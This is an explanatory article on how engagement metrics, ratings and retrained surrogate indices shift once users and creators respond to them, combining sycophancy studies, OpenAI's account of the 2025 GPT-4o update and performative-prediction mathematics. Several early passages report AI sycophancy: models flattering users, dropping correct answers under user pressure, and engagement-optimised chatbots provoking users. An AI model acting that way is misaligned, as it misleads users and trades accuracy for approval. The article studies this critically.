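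Users who correct an assistant can also be wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a factual test in which a simulated user kept pressing a model to accept a different answer. Under this pressure, GPT-5.4-mini was accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions and 81.9% of the time when its instructions put accuracy first. People who discover that an assistant gives way may start to push back more often. The log would show a correction followed by agreement, just as it would if the assistant had fixed a real mistake.

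The clearest evidence on session length comes from systems that optimise for it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested chatbots that favoured messages likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation. These chatbots produced more controversial or unfriendly messages, and some went off topic more often. The paper suggests that the chatbot may have been provoking people into responding once more. This is a learner-driven failure. However, optimising for several of the signals did improve annotators' overall judgement of the messages.

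Sessions could get shorter or longer as users gain experience. They will get shorter for someone who has learnt to put everything into one request, and longer for someone who trusts the assistant with a whole report. A team can't tell whether either change is an improvement without knowing the task.

Abandonment is even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they came for or may have given up. Zhu and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from chat logs. They also suggest that someone who gets a mediocre summary may conclude that the assistant can't do better. If users stop bringing the assistant the kinds of tasks it has done badly, abandonment will fall even if its answers haven't improved.

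### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

Agreeable answers tend to get good ratings even when they serve people badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users excessively. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it.

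*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) compared an agreeable assistant with a condemning one. People who got the agreeable assistant rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 10% less willing to repair the conflict under discussion. Part of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of the condemning assistant, since the experiment had no neutral version.

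Naveed and Fain included the model's default behaviour in two studies of about 200 people each. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but versions instructed to flatter scored no better than the default. In the factual test under pressure, the most flattering version was accurate 8.7% of the time and the default 59.6%, yet their ratings were not significantly different. But the people rating the flattering version were discussing policy or getting feedback on emails, so few would have seen it abandon a correct fact. Groups of about 50 could also have been too small to detect modest differences.

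In these experiments, people misjudged the answers they rated, even though no deployed metric had changed their behaviour. A system trained on such ratings can therefore learn to flatter users before they adapt to any metric. This seems to explain most of what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

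According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched the update.

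Three days gave users little time to develop new rating habits. The training favoured answers that people would already rate highly, and OpenAI then approved the model using A/B tests that relied partly on the same kind of reaction. OpenAI described its assessment as early and said several other changes may have contributed, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

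In the same post, OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Such a change can alter how often a thumbs-up indicates a good answer, even if people rate each kind of answer as before. Suppose that 90% of approved coding answers are good, but only 60% of approved personal advice is. If advice grows from 10% to 40% of the approved answers, the share that are good falls from 87% to 78%. An index fitted to all requests together before the shift would then overestimate the assistant's quality, but one fitted separately for each kind of request would still work.

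The growth in personal advice may have made the flattery more harmful, but it doesn't by itself explain why this update flattered people more than the previous version did. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Users' tastes may also move towards what the assistant gives them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this mathematically. People choose among a generative model's outputs, the next version trains on their choices, and their preferences drift towards that version's average output. If training uses nothing else, an output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one. Ratings would then look excellent, partly because people had come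 to like what they were used to. The drift is an assumption of the mathematical model, so its speed among real users is an open question.

Learning about flattery might change users' ratings of a chatbot more than it changes the harm from flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured people's trust in a chatbot and their willingness to make amends after a conflict. As its title states, the labels changed perceptions of the chatbot but not its influence. If users became more sceptical, a team that relied on ratings could wrongly conclude that the chatbot was influencing them less.

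### Return visits

How good a surrogate return visits are depends heavily on the outcome the team cares about. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who interacted more intensively with social chatbots at the start had about twice the odds of still using them later. But sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. These are associations, and loneliness could lead people both to use a chatbot more and to feel worse. Still, frequent visits could predict retention correctly while being a poor guide to whether people were better off.

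Users' reasons for returning may also change. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. If sycophancy makes talking to people feel harder and less satisfying, as the title reports, users may return to the assistant because talking to people has become less appealing. The researchers set the number of conversations, so the study doesn't show how often users would have returned by choice.

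Zhu and colleagues found that people whose first few requests were phrased in more varied ways kept using the service for longer. This may be because people who already planned to use it a lot experimented more. If so, prompting other users to vary their phrasing would raise the signal without changing retention.

### Strategic labellers

Companies also train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people making these choices, known as labellers, could misreport their preferences to get a model they like. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single labeller who does this can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost worthless to the group.

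As a simplified example, suppose nine labellers value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and a tenth values them the other way round. The average value is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so the system should choose A. Answer B contains a table, but none of the labellers cares whether an answer has one.

The training method estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. The tenth labeller therefore picks the answer with a table in every comparison, even when they have no real preference. If the method estimates that a table is worth 10 points to this person, B's average rises to $(1+10)/10=1.1$. Everyone now gets B, which is really worth 0.1 to them on average.

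The proof uses one existing method for combining labellers' preferences and doesn't estimate how often such manipulation happens. With $k$ labellers, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that taking a median of the labellers' estimated preferences does much better under extra assumptions, but removes the incentive to lie only approximately.

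Paid labelling resembles this model in some ways, since each worker judges a set of examples chosen by someone else. But a worker who will never use the product may care more about finishing quickly than about what the model learns. Ordinary users care about the answers they get, but they choose which questions to ask and which answers to rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so one person's ratings could hardly have changed it. The result is more relevant to specialised topics that few people rate, or to organised groups.

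Some users give misleading praise. Liu and colleagues found people praising a model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. These users were trying to influence the rest of the conversation and probably weren't thinking about training, but a model later trained on this praise would still learn to comply with such requests.

### Targets at work and software agents

Some people may use an assistant more because someone else tracks their usage. Suppose an employer ranks staff by how often they use one, and a worker who needs it 30 times a week has a target of 50. The worker has a reason to send 20 requests they don't need. These requests increase sessions and return visits. The worker is also unlikely to rephrase them or complain, since they don't care about the answers, so they appear more satisfied to the team that runs the assistant.

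Six-month retention might also hold up, because the employer pays for the service and still enforces the target. Usage could collapse once the employer drops the target. This follows from the incentives in the example, but measuring how much such targets distort real metrics would require workplace data.

Software agents that act for users could also distort these signals. An agent that checks prices every morning produces daily return visits whether or not anyone reads the results. Another might resubmit a request until the output passes an automatic test. Its retries could indicate bad answers more reliably than a person's, at least until somebody changes the test. If a team pools data from agents and people, rates of rephrasing and return visits would change whenever the mix changed, so the team should record which requests came from software.

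### What carries over from feeds

Experiments show directly that agreeable answers raise ratings and stated intentions to return, and that people rewrite their prompts when given a better image model. The idea that users will learn to steer an assistant through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or time on the page comes mainly from research on feeds, including the experiment in which people rated more songs after reading that likes mattered.

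*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) treats such comparisons as a source of hypotheses to test. One reason for caution is that people can ask an assistant for a different answer in words, so they have less need to send indirect signals. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations is more like a feed, because a user's reaction may affect answers in later conversations.

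A surrogate index depends most on the link between these signals and what users do months later, but there is less evidence about that link than any other. The 13% increase in people's stated likelihood of returning came from a question they answered straight after a single conversation.

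## Predicting how a metric behaves after deployment

Teams usually plan to keep refitting a metric that people respond to. As six-month outcomes arrive for people who used the new system, the team refits the surrogate index, deploys the result and repeats. Refitting corrects the index when the relationship between its signals and the long-term outcome has changed. But every refit changes what the metric rewards, so people respond again. How strongly they respond determines whether the process settles and affects how good the result is.

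### The distribution map

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a surrogate index, and let $z$ be one person's signals and eventual outcome. Ordinary statistics assumes that $z$ comes from a fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$.

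Such a map can come from the individual cost-benefit choices of strategic classification, but it can also describe any other kind of response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. The prediction fails even though nobody has tried to manipulate it.

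If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, for instance the squared error of a prediction, the performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

$$PR(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits its own data better than any other model would:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

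A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that its deployment produced, so refitting on that data returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

A team can therefore check for stability by refitting on current data and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check for optimality this way, because current data show only how people respond to the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

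The basic framework also assumes that people's response to a model doesn't depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data both times. But creators who have learnt to write cliffhangers won't forget how when the platform stops rewarding cliffhangers. The calculations below are best read as describing how people behave once they have finished adjusting to each version.

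### A signal that people can push

Suppose a platform scores videos by a signal $s$, and wants to predict each video's contribution to long-term retention, $q$. It multiplies the signal by a weight $w$ and pays creators according to the result. The higher the weight, the more effort creators put into raising the signal:

$$s = q + w\cdot g$$

Here $g$ is a creator's propensity to game the metric, which is unrelated to $q$, and gaming does not change $q$. All three quantities are deviations from their averages, because adjusting the intercept would correct for any shift that everyone shares. The variance of $q$ is scaled to 1, and the variance of $g$ is $k$.

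Before deployment nobody games, so $s=q$ and the best weight is 1. Once a weight $w$ is live, the signal has variance $1+kw^2$, and its covariance with $q$ is still 1. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance divided by the variance, so the next refit gives

$$w_{\text{next}}=\frac{1}{1+kw^2}$$

With $k=1$, the first refit cuts the weight from 1 to 0.50. Creators then game half as much, so the signal looks more trustworthy and the second refit raises the weight to 0.80. The third lowers it to 0.61. The swings get smaller, and the weight settles at 0.682, the solution of $kw^3+w=1$.

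The average squared error of a deployed weight is

$$E\big[(q-ws)^2\big]=(1-w)^2+kw^4$$

The first term comes from underweighting real differences between videos, and the second comes from gaming. Giving every video the average score would produce an error of 1. The original weight of 1 also produces an error of 1 after deployment, so an index that was perfect on past data becomes no more accurate than using no index. At the stable weight, the error is 0.318.

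A weight slightly below the stable value of 0.682 gives a lower error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives $2kw^3+w=1$, so the optimum for $k=1$ is $w=0.590$, with an error of 0.289. The condition for stability is the same equation without the 2. A refit treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, so it ignores how a lower weight would discourage gaming. Deliberately underweighting a signal is a policy choice with its own drawbacks, but a team that only retrains will never discover the option, because each refit at 0.682 returns 0.682.

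| | Weight, $k=1$ | Error | Weight, $k=9$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Signal ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result of retraining | 0.682 | 0.318 | Alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 | 5.24 and 0.76 |
| Stable weight | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Optimal weight | 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

To find the optimum, a team has to try weights other than those that best fit its data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses one method, which is to split the population in half, deploy two slightly different models and move towards the one with the lower realised loss. In the example with $k=1$, weights of 0.63 and 0.73 would give errors of 0.294 and 0.357, so the team would move towards the lower weight. The platform has to split the creators and pay each of them under only one weight. If it splits viewers instead,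 every creator faces a blend of both weights and the two halves show much the same amount of gaming.

### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. This distance is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so the data constrain the model tightly. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

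To see why retraining converges, take two models a distance $\Delta$ apart. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. At the best fit to the first dataset, the slope of the loss is zero. On the second dataset, the slope at that same point can be at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. Since the slope changes by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance, the best fit to the second dataset must lie within $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$ of the first. So if $G(\theta)$ is the model that a refit returns after $\theta$ has been live,

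$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Let $\theta'$ be the stable model, which refitting doesn't change. Each refit multiplies the distance to $\theta'$ by at most $\rho=\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\rho$ is one half, ten refits reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model is close to every optimal one if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\gamma$ and the loss isn't too sensitive to changes in the data.

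A team chooses its loss, so it can usually work out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but it has to estimate $\varepsilon$ by deploying different models and observing the response. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining can converge even when it fails. The gaming example doesn't meet it, because the theorem requires every data point to add curvature and a video with a signal of zero adds none. But the same reasoning applies to the example directly. Near the stable weight, a small change in the deployed weight changes the next fitted weight by $-2kw^3 = -2(1-w)$ times as much. For $k=1$ this factor is $-0.64$, so each refit overshoots the stable weight but ends up about a third closer to it.

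Convergence in a few rounds can still take years. Starting from a weight of 1, getting within 0.01 of the stable weight takes eight refits. If each refit has to wait for six-month outcomes, the process takes four years.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that a model refitted on the same number of new observations each time never quite settles, even when people respond only by shifting the average. Random error from the limited data in one fit changes people's behaviour, which affects the next fit. If a one-unit change in the model shifts the average by 0.9 units, the variance of the model around the stable point eventually reaches about 5.3 times the variance from sampling alone. Small, continuing drift in a model's weights therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users have found a new way to game the metric.

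### When retraining alternates

The gaming example converges only if $2(1-w)$ is below 1, so the stable weight $w$ must exceed one half. This happens when $k$ is below 4, which means that gaming at the stable point adds less variance to the signal than real differences between videos do.

For larger $k$, retraining jumps between two weights. Call them $w$ and $v$. Each must be the refit that follows the other:

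$$v(1+kw^2)=1,\qquad w(1+kv^2)=1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(v-w)(1-kwv)=0$. The weights are different, so their product must be $1/k$. Putting $kwv=1$ back into the first equation gives $v+w=1$. The two weights are therefore

$$\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4/k}}{2}$$

which are real and different only if $k>4$. For $k=9$ they are 0.87 and 0.13.

When the weight is 0.87, creators game the signal heavily, so it looks nearly worthless in the next refit, which cuts the weight to 0.13. Most of the gaming then stops, so the signal looks excellent in the following refit, which raises the weight back to 0.87. That weight has an error of 0.13 on the data collected at the lower weight, but 5.24 after deployment, which is five times the error from ignoring the signal. The average error over the two phases is 3. A team that evaluates each new version on the latest data would approve the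 0.87 weight every time, and would see the metric fail after every other release without knowing why.

Plain retraining fails here because its steps are too large to reach the good stable weight, which is 0.404. Kabra and Patel suggest penalizing large changes from the previous model. Moving only halfway to each new fit has a similar effect, and takes the weight from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40 in three refits. Fitting on all the data collected so far also works here, but the heavily gamed first period stays in the dataset and slows convergence. The first five refits then give weights of 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.32.

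### Settling in the wrong place

Slower retraining leads to the stable model, which may be much worse than the optimal one. In the gaming example with $k=1$, it has about 10% more error. Kabra and Patel show that the gap can be far larger when a model changes how spread out the outcomes are. Suppose that raising a prediction by one unit raises the mean and standard deviation of the outcome by half a unit each. Retraining keeps the prediction equal to the mean but does not account for the extra spread that a high prediction causes, so it ends up with twice the optimal error.

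A penalty on large parameters can provably move the resting point to the optimum, but the right penalty depends on how people respond. In the gaming example, the penalty has to equal $kw^2$ at the optimal weight, which is the variance that gaming adds to the signal there. A team that knew this number could calculate the optimal weight without retraining.

The performatively optimal model isn't necessarily good for anyone, either. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example that also works for retention. Suppose 60% of one group of users and 40% of another would stay if the service made no predictions. The service gives more attention to users it expects to keep, so each group's actual retention moves away from its original level by three tenths of the distance between the prediction and 50%.

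The stable model predicts 64% and 36%, and both predictions come true. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 75% and 25%. Actual retention is then 67.5% and 32.5%, so both predictions are wrong by 7.5 points, yet the squared error falls slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225, because the exaggerated predictions make the two groups easier to tell apart by widening the difference between them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A team that minimizes prediction error could steer users without meaning to. In this case, it would neglect the users most likely to leave, while overall retention stayed at 50%.

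### Strong responses and many parameters

A team can find the stable point for a single weight by trial and error whatever $k$ is, but with many parameters there may be no practical way to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that once $\rho$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. The result holds even for squared error and for data that shift linearly as the model changes.

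The paper also proves that the number of refits can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, no matter how the team chooses the next model to try. A stronger penalty can avoid this growth by bringing $\rho$ below 1, but it may also remove the meaningful stable points.

These worst-case results don't show that a typical feed is this hard to stabilise, and retraining an index with three weights leaves few parameters to search over. But no general guarantee covers retraining a large model, so anyone who proposes to rely on it needs some reason to think that users and creators respond weakly, or that their response has a structure that helps.

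When decisions depend on a threshold, even a model with one parameter may have no stable version. Perdomo and colleagues describe such a case, which can be illustrated by a service that gives a discount to anyone whose predicted chance of staying is below one half. Suppose everyone with a discount stays and everyone without one leaves. If the model predicts 0, everyone gets a discount and stays, so the refit model predicts 1. The discounts then stop, everyone leaves, and the next refit predicts 0 again. No small $\varepsilon$ can describe this response, because a tiny change in the prediction around one half can change whether everyone stays or leaves.

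In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both problems by using several models at once. The team deploying the models retrains on the whole history, then serves each person a model chosen at random from the series. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for suitably curved losses, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. In the discount example, the predictions approach one half.

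Here, a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. A stable mixture can still predict poorly, for example by predicting one half for people who will definitely stay or definitely leave. Randomising over the two alternating weights in the gaming example wouldn't give a stable mixture, because its average error is 3, while a single weight of 0.22 fitted to the pooled data would have an error of 0.78 on the same data. The guarantee depends on fitting each model to the full history.

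The number of deployments also matters, since a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. A follow-up by Farina and Perdomo (2026), *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduces the number needed to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when the precision is high. This is far fewer deployments than earlier methods needed, but if each one requires six months of outcomes, even an index with ten weights could take many years. When the response is weak enough for Perdomo and colleagues' condition to hold, averaging the parameters of the models in this mixture gives a single stable model, so the platform does not need to randomise.

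### Retraining on watch time

Strong feedback is less of a problem if it has a simple form. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The average watch time is $a f^{*}+b f$, where $f$ is the prediction, $f^{*}$ is the stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, $a$ is the strength of that signal, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback.

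Hardt adds a penalty $d$ on large predictions. The squared-error loss and the penalty together give the update

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a f^{*}+b f_t}{1+d}$$

Suppose the stable part of a video's watch time is 4 minutes and $b=1.5$. Without a penalty, a first prediction of 4 minutes leads to predictions of 10, 19 and then 32.5 minutes, and they would grow forever if the formula held at any length. With $d=1$, each refit multiplies the distance from the resting point by $1.5/2=0.75$, and the prediction settles at 8 minutes. The process converges if the size of $b$ is below $1+d$, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is.

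The penalty changes the level of the predictions. When the prediction is 8 minutes, people watch for $4+1.5\times8=16$ minutes. A second video with a stable part of 6 minutes would get a prediction of 12, so the ranking and the ratio between the two are right even though both predictions are half the true watch time. This may be good enough for choosing what to show, but not for a surrogate index that has to estimate by how many percentage points a product change will change retention, unless the team first converts the predictions back.

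If only the ranking matters, the team can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal under any amount of positive feedback, from nearly any starting point. He gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. With those proportions, his bound on the error in direction falls by a tenth per refit, so a tenfold reduction takes up to 22 refits. That is about three weeks if the system retrains daily and 11 years if it retrains every six months.

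The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose video A has a stable part of 10 minutes and $b=0.2$, while video B has 8 minutes and $b=0.6$, perhaps because people watch B mainly when it is shown to them. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 12.5 minutes for A and 20 for B, so B wrongly ranks first. A penalty of 1 leaves B slightly ahead, and a penalty of 2 puts A first. Larger penalties reduce the distortion, but a team needs some idea of how much $b$ varies to know how large a penalty to use.

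### Estimating the feedback from two refits

In Hardt's model, a team can measure $b$ without waiting for retraining to converge. The stable part is the same in every round, so it cancels when one update is subtracted from the next:

$$f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}=\frac{b}{1+d}\,(f_{t+1}-f_t)$$

With $d=1$ and the 4-minute video, the predictions go from 4 to 5 to 5.75. The second change is 0.75 times the first, so $b=0.75\times2=1.5$. The stable part is then $2\times(5-0.75\times4)=4$ minutes. If feedback varies between videos, the team can repeat the calculation for each one.

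The same shortcut works fairly well in the gaming example, even though the response there isn't linear. From the first three weights for $k=1$ (1, 0.50 and 0.80), it predicts a resting point of 0.69, when the true value is 0.68. For $k=9$ it predicts 0.53 instead of 0.40, which is still better than alternating. So someone planning to retrain should keep every past version and its fitted weights, since two refits may be enough to show whether the process is approaching a stable point, and roughly where.

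The method fails if the stable part changes between refits. Suppose a holiday adds half a minute to the video's stable watch time before the second refit. The prediction then goes from 5 to 6 instead of 5.75, and the team calculates that $b=2$ and that the stable part is 2 minutes, half of what it would have calculated without the holiday. Sampling error causes similarly large errors when the predictions have hardly changed, because the calculation divides by the first change in the prediction.

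### What retraining can recover

Hardt suggests that the stable signal in watch time might be a video's quality. But retraining finds only the stable part of whatever the platform records. Suppose one video has 5 minutes that viewers are glad to have watched and 3 minutes of padding that they sit through to reach the ending. Another has 6 good minutes and no padding. If people would watch this way wherever the platform placed the videos, the stable parts are 8 and 6 minutes, and retraining estimates them correctly but ranks the worse video first.

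Retraining on watch time therefore removes the effect of the platform's own promotion but not the other things that make people watch. Refitting worked better in the gaming example because each refit compared the signal with $q$, the outcome the platform cared about. If the platform had refitted on the signal alone, it would have become very good at predicting a signal distorted by gaming.

A team that says its metric "retrains daily" should be able to say which outcome the metric is retrained to predict. Daily retraining on clicks keeps the click predictions up to date, but clicks can still become less informative about retention.

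### When the world changes too

Both the convergence results and the two-refit shortcut are simplest when the model is the only thing that changes the data. In practice rivals launch, seasons change and new users arrive. Lee and Zrnic call the mixed case partially performative prediction, and write the data distribution in round $t$ as

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

A share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from $P_t$, which the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model as before.

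People who don't respond to the metric make retraining more stable. If they are a constant share $\alpha$ of the population, the condition for convergence weakens to $\varepsilon<\gamma/\big((1-\alpha)\beta\big)$, so when half the population doesn't respond, the condition allows twice the sensitivity. In the gaming example, a share $\alpha$ of creators who never game reduces $k$ to $(1-\alpha)k$. With $k=9$, retraining stops alternating once more than five ninths of creators never game. If these creators later learn to game, a system that has retrained without trouble for years could start to alternate even though its code hasn't changed.

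If the unresponsive part is changing, the stable model moves, and each refit moves toward where it was in the last round. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with having the right stable model in every round, is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Slow drift therefore adds little loss, but large unpredictable changes can add a lot. Refitting on the latest data doesn't help much if the next round will be different again.

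In a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, some simulated applicants adjusted their features to get a better score and others didn't. A larger share of applicants who didn't adjust reduced the extra loss from retraining if that group stayed the same from round to round, but increased it if the group changed at random.

The six-month wait before each refit makes outside drift more important. Between refits, the stable weights could move because creators have learnt something, because a rival has taken the least committed users, or both. The sequence of refitted weights looks much the same in each case.

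## Testing whether a metric still predicts the outcome

Randomised experiments can separate some of the possible causes of a change in the refitted weights, but only if participants have enough time and reason to change their behaviour, and in most A/B tests they have neither.

### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Experiments on online platforms typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. That is often too short to show the full effect of a change. Participants in their industry workshop said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect starts at zero and grows along a simple exponential curve, a seven-day test measures about 15% of the long-run effect and a six-month test about 98%.

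*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the internet radio service Pandora varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. The group with the most advertisements got more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners joined every group. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have suggested.

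Other effects shrink over time. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test of a new search feature on the Chinese app WeChat, with about 1.3 million users. The feature's effect on how often people searched rose sharply for two weeks, then settled at a slightly lower level.

Running a test for longer reveals little about how creators will adapt to a metric, because adapting may not benefit them until the full launch. Suppose a platform tries a new metric on 1% of viewers, and that recutting a video to suit the metric would raise its views by 20% among those viewers but lower them by 1% among everyone else. A creator who recut the video would lose about 0.8% of its views during the test but gain 20% after a full launch.

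If some creators respond during the test anyway, treated and control viewers both see the changed videos, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the response.

### Long holdouts and changes of sign

A team can measure the long-term outcome directly by keeping a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, on the old system. A team that uses a surrogate needs to know how often the direct measurement would have changed its decision.

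Most workshop participants thought a change's long-run effect rarely has the opposite sign to its short-run effect. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The 95% agreement that Zhang and colleagues found at Netflix fits this view. The size of an effect changes more often. In a Pinterest experiment with badges, a 7% increase in daily users later fell to 2.5%.

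The Netflix result is reassuring about surrogates that a team keeps up to date. Zhang and colleagues fitted each index on data from the same members just before the test, or on data from a similar test. They didn't examine how well an index fitted years earlier would have done, so the result may not hold for an old metric.

Sigerson and colleagues also list exceptions, several of which involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula, including terms that penalised clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. A team deciding after a month would have had a good statistical case for dropping the quality terms.

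YouTube did the opposite and lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent also fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Participants mentioned aggressive selling in games and some pricing experiments as other cases where the short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs.

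It is hard to estimate from these examples how often effects reverse. Teams usually stop tests with very large effects, good or bad, and tend to reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. If YouTube had cancelled its change at three weeks because watch time was down, nobody would have seen the recovery. But participants thought that reversals are overrepresented in published accounts because they make better stories. A team that penalises clickbait or rewards engagement should probably expect more reversals than one that changes a button, but we can't tell from the evidence how many more.

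Nearly all these experiments randomised users, so they miss most of the creators' response. At Facebook, publishers still got most of their traffic from users whose feeds used the full ranking formula, so they had little new reason to write clickbait. If Facebook had removed the quality terms for everyone, publishers would probably have written more clickbait, and activity might have fallen sooner or further.

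A long holdout can also become hard to interpret because the rest of the product keeps changing. After two years without updates, the holdout's version of the product differs from everyone else's in hundreds of ways. A team that wants to test a metric should therefore give the holdout every update except the new metric, though this takes more engineering work.

### Switching both groups to the same version

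Waiting shows how large the total effect is, but not how much of it comes from people changing their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolated the behavioural part for advertisements on its search page. Google wanted to measure ad blindness, where people learn to ignore advertisements, and ad sightedness, where they learn to notice them more.

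Write $Y(\text{past},\text{now})$ for the average click rate of people who had one version for the past few months and have the same or another version now. A long A/B test compares $Y(B,B)$ with $Y(A,A)$. This mixes the immediate effect of version B with whatever people have learnt from it. Google therefore ended the test by giving both groups version A, and compared

$$Y(B,A)-Y(A,A)$$

Both groups now have the same version, so a difference between them must come from their earlier experience. Suppose B showed more advertisements of lower quality. If people who had B now click on 4.7% of advertisements and the other group clicks on 5.0%, three months of B have made people 6% less likely to click.

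The drawback is that the team learns nothing until the test is over. Google's solution was to run a second experiment alongside the first. Each day it picked a new random group from people who normally had A, and gave them B for that day only. The comparison is then

$$Y(B,B)-Y(A,B)$$

Everyone in this comparison has B today, but only one group has had it for long, so the team can track how people learn as it happens. Google identified people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, and called the method cookie-cookie-day.

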